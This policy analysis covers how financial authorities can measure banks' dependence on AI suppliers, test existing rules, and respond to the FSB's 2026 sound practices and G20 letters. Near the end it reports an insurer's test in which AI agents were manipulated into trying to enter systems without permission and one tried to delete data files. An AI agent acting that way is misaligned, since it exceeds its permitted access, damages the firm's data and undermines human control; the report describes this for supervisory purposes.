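In a hypothetical country with five banks, the two largest use an AI service from supplier P to screen payments for fraud, and cannot safely release payments without it. The third buys its screening from a software vendor whose product also runs on P's service. The other two use supplier Q.

| Bank | Share of banking assets | Screening service | Dependence on P |
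|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | Supplier P | Direct |
| B | 25% | Supplier P | Direct |
| C | 15% | Vendor running on P | Through the vendor |
| D | 12% | Supplier Q | None known |
| E | 8% | Supplier Q | None known |

A survey that counts firms would show that 40% of banks depend on P. Weighted by assets, the figure is 65%. If the authority also records nth parties, it will find that bank C depends on P indirectly, which raises the exposure to 80% of assets. Bank C may have correctly answered every question about its own suppliers without mentioning P.

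The authority still doesn't know how much damage a failure at P would do, so it should next ask each bank how long it can manage without the service and how long it would take to switch suppliers. A bank that can check payments by hand for two days can cover a one-day switch but not a three-month one. Bank C has to ask its vendor how long a switch would take, since only the vendor can move the product off P.

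The authority should also ask each bank which substitute it would use. If A, B and C all name Q, which now serves banks with 20% of assets, Q would suddenly have to serve the whole country and might not have the computing power. Q might also rent its computers from the same cloud company as P, in which case one failure could stop both.

If bank A shows in a test that it can switch to Q within hours, the exposure to a long outage at P alone falls from 80% of assets to 40%, the combined share of B and C. If the authority later learns that P and Q share a cloud company, switching would not protect bank A from a failure at that company, and all five banks are exposed.

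## Checking the rules and building supervisors' capacity

An authority that knows how many of its banks depend on supplier P still has to find out whether its rules would limit the damage if P failed. The FSB recommended this kind of check in 2024 but did not explain how to do it. An authority can take one vulnerability, list the existing duties that apply to it, and check whether each duty covers the AI case and who is exempt from that duty or otherwise not covered by it.

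### Testing the rules on supplier P

Banks in many countries are already subject to three kinds of rules that are relevant to P. Rules on third-party risk require a bank to examine a supplier before signing a contract and plan how it would leave. Rules on operational resilience require it to keep critical operations running through a disruption, or restore them quickly. Rules on model risk require it to test a model before use and again after a significant change. These rules can all apply to an AI service that screens payments even if they don't mention AI, but they leave gaps.

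| Event | Existing duty | What the duty leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| P's service fails for a week | Keep payments running | Every bank may plan to switch to Q, which cannot serve them all |
| Bank C's vendor loses access to P | Examine the vendor | C may have no right to question P |
| P changes its model without notice | Retest a changed model | The banks don't know there is anything to retest |
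| A bank downloads an open-weight model | Test it before use | Third-party rules based on contracts don't apply |

These gaps need different remedies. An authority could require banks to have contracts that make suppliers notify them of model changes, though a small bank has little bargaining power with a global supplier. The rush to Q is harder to prevent, because each bank's plan would work if the other banks didn't switch too. Only the authority can see all the plans, so it would have to compare them or run an exercise in which every bank tries to switch on the same day.

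None of the three duties applies to P, the developer of its model or the cloud company they rely on. Financial authorities usually influence such companies only through their contracts with banks. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act also lets EU supervisors oversee technology suppliers that they designate as critical. To designate the right ones, supervisors need to know which firms rely on each supplier and for what. If their data cover only the banks' direct contracts, they may designate the cloud company and overlook the model developer.

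The rules do worse on the same test when the risk is market correlation. A fund has to manage its own risks, but it has no duty to trade differently from its competitors, and it is hard to imagine a workable rule that would require it to. Circuit breakers take effect only after the selling has started.

### Technology-neutral or AI-specific rules

The authorities interviewed in 2025 preferred technology-neutral rules, which apply to a risk whatever technology causes it. The FSB said in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a consultation report of 10 June 2026, that it and the standard-setting bodies also preferred such rules, though some of these bodies had issued AI-specific guidance as well. The banks and insurers at the PRA's roundtables took a similar view and saw no immediate need for AI-specific rules.

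The case for neutrality is that a wrong refusal harms a borrower just as much whether it comes from a language model, an old scoring formula or a careless loan officer. A rule about refusals covers all three. It also doesn't require authorities to agree on a definition of AI, which they haven't done, and it gives banks no reason to keep a worse system to avoid extra paperwork.

The best objection to technology-neutral rules is that regulators wrote many of them with older technology in mind, assuming that a model stays the same between tests and that a person makes the important decisions. A bank whose AI agent chooses its own steps could comply with such a rule and still have little control over the agent. Broad wording also leaves firms unsure what a rule requires, as many UK firms found when they applied their model-risk principles to models from outside suppliers. Supporters can answer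 that an authority only has to publish guidance on how the existing duty applies.

Some legislators want more than that. The EU's AI Act classifies AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk and sets specific duties for it. In the UK, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities in January 2026 for taking a wait-and-see approach. It asked for AI-specific stress tests and guidance on how existing consumer protection rules apply to AI. The committee's position is closer to the regulators' than its tone suggests, because the guidance would explain rules that firms already have to follow.

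The case for AI-specific rules is strongest where AI creates a problem that older systems did not have. For example, an AI agent might try to open a file that nobody gave it access to, which a scoring formula cannot do. A rule written for agents can require a person's approval for specific actions, and an examiner can check whether the bank obtained it.

However, such rules may go out of date quickly. The FSB's own June draft, for example, suggested that firms could adapt their human-resources controls to AI agents and treat them as "synthetic employees", according to The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). By October the FSB had dropped the idea, which it could do easily because this was only guidance. If a legislature had put the same idea into law in June, that law would probably still have been in force in October.

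For banks and insurers, technology-neutral duties with AI-specific guidance therefore look like the better arrangement, as long as authorities keep the guidance current. But financial rules don't apply to model developers that aren't financial firms, so authorities would need new powers over those developers or would have to keep relying on the banks' contracts with them.

### Supervisors' skills

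Most of the 64 financial regulators in one survey lacked skills in data science and IT. The shortage affects every step of the test above. An examiner who cannot follow how a bank tested its fraud model has to accept the bank's account, and the bank may be relying on its supplier's.

More recent evidence concerns tools rather than staff. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which sets standards for securities markets, finalised a toolkit for supervising AI on 25 May 2026. Some of its members were experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems, which IOSCO calls "AI as a judge", according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. These experiments don't show that the shortage of skills has eased, and the shortage may even be a reason for them.

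SupTech could help authorities most with tedious work on data they already hold. If five banks list P under four different company names, a matching program can find the connection. A language model can read thousands of incident reports and pick out those that involve AI, which FSB members found hard to do. But no software can find information that the reporting form doesn't cover. SupTech can make skilled staff more productive, but the authority still needs them to check the results. If a supervisor's own tools also run on P, an outage at P would disable them at the same time as the banks' tools.

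Cooperation can help authorities that are short of expertise. A small authority can borrow definitions and survey questions from a larger one, and several authorities can question a global supplier together instead of separately. Cooperation works less well for confidential data, because the law may stop an authority from sharing what a bank has told it. It also can't give authorities a power that none of them has. If none of them may inspect a model developer, they depend on the developer's goodwill.

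### The 12 sound practices

The FSB's main work on AI in 2026 was addressed to financial firms rather than to authorities. Its June consultation report proposed 12 sound practices for firms that adopt AI:

- Practices 1 to 4 cover the organisation as a whole: oversight by the board, clear responsibilities, risk management and the ability to adapt.
- Practices 5 to 10 cover each use of AI from selection to operation: risk assessment, choice of technology, data, explainability, performance and human oversight.
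- Practices 11 and 12 cover cyber and IT security and third-party risk.

The FSB called the practices a "menu" and wrote that they were not meant to establish an international standard. Large firms, and firms that use AI in critical functions, may need stronger practices, while smaller ones can pick those that are relevant or adapt them. Michelle Bowman, the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, chairs the FSB committee responsible. She said in the press release (FSB, 2026) that the report "establishes clear safeguards", which somewhat overstates what a menu of practices does.

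The practices are voluntary but may still affect what firms do. Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, predicted that they would influence supervisors and advised firms to compare their own governance with them. An examiner cannot penalise a bank for ignoring a voluntary practice but can ask why it did, and many banks would rather follow the practice than explain why they haven't.

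Firms and others had six weeks to comment. The FSB's list of responses (2026) includes the American Bankers Association, the Association of German Banks, an association of US property insurers, smaller AI companies and individuals. The Global Financial Markets Association welcomed the consultation and praised the FSB's leadership on the subject (GFMA, 2026). The association had good reason to be polite, since the guidance does not bind its members.

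### What changed in the final report

The FSB published the final report on 15 October 2026, on schedule. It kept the 12 practices and their voluntary status, and added material on AI agents, documentation, transparency and third-party risk, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026).

The changes on agents were the most substantial. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report, says the FSB wants more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses and wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval. The June draft had already proposed human approval for high-risk actions, such as payments above a certain size. The FSB attributed the tougher text to the feedback, firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls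 involved.

The FSB improved on "synthetic employees" by replacing it with a warning that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. Controls for staff assume a lot of shared understanding. An insurer can tell a claims manager to cut costs without adding that valid claims must still be paid, but it cannot safely assume that an agent will know this.

In a case study in the final report, a large life insurer tested its AI agents and found that they could be manipulated into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and that one tried to delete data files. A single case cannot show how common this weakness is, and no authority yet collects the figures needed to measure it.

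### Bailey's letters to the G20

In June, the FSB said it had not designed the practices to deal with the new risks from frontier models, the most capable AI models, though some would help firms respond to them. Bailey (2026) took up these risks in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, dated 28 August, and also warned that markets were vulnerable to a disorderly correction.

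Bailey stressed frontier models' potential effect on cyber risk. According to the FSB's summary of the letter, he asked authorities to support the safe release and deployment of models, and asked financial firms to make sure that they could recover from an attack and that their critical suppliers were resilient. He also warned that many jurisdictions lack effective procedures for managing how developers build and release such models, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*.

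This goes beyond what Knot said in July 2024, when he took some comfort from authorities' existing frameworks. Those frameworks govern how a bank uses a model, but they do little about an attacker who uses one, because the attacker is not a customer of the bank's supplier and does not follow compliance rules. PYMNTS read the letter as a call to move safety controls to developers. Finance ministers were a sensible audience for that, since they can propose laws and most financial supervisors cannot.

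Bailey's next letter, sent on 12 October, shortly before the ministers met in Bangkok, introduced the finished practices and a separate consultation on modernising regulation and supervision. The consultation proposes principles for making both more efficient and more focused on risk. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reports that the safe adoption of AI would remain an important part of the FSB's agenda in 2027 because the technology is developing so fast.

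The FSB's Plenary met in Basel on 16 and 17 November and made AI one of its priorities for 2027, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported in *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念*. The Plenary also raised concerns about the debt that companies are taking on to invest in AI. Some may struggle to repay it if AI earns less than they expect. To monitor this risk, authorities need figures on who has lent to AI companies, which a survey of how banks use AI would not provide.

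### Whether guidance for firms helps authorities see more

The sound practices do not close the authorities' data gaps. The FSB asked seven questions in its consultation, including whether the practices were clear, flexible and well illustrated. None of the questions covered what information authorities need or how they should collect it.

The practices could make data collection easier, however. Under practice 3, firms should keep records of their AI use, and under practice 12 they should consider concentration in their supply chains. If the banks in the invented country did both well, bank C's records would show its dependence on P. The authority would still have to collect and combine every bank's records. The banks would also have to record the same things in the same way, but the FSB left each firm to adapt the practices to its own circumstances. To use these records, an authority could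 specify a few common fields, such as the supplier, the supplier's own suppliers and the time needed to switch, and require firms to report them once a year.

The FSB itself still had to work with old data. In the June report it wrote that AI adoption "appears to have accelerated" since its 2024 report. To show which kinds of firm were furthest ahead, it cited surveys and talks with industry, and the footnote links to the Bank of England and FCA's 2024 survey, which can't show an acceleration since 2024. The FSB was very probably right about the trend, as later surveys suggest, but it had much the same data problem as the authorities it had written about two years earlier.

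No authority appears to have announced adopting the FSB's 2025 indicators as a set. The Bank of Japan publicised the final sound practices on 16 October 2026 in a notice titled *金融安定理事会による最終報告書「AIの責任ある導入に関する健全な実務慣行」の公表について*, but publicising guidance for firms is a much smaller step than collecting new data from them. The UK's 2026 survey overlaps with several of the indicators, including materiality, autonomy and reliance on third parties, but the Bank of England and FCA were already asking about all three in 2024, a year before the FSB published its list. The overlap is therefore better evidence that the FSB learned from the UK than the reverse.
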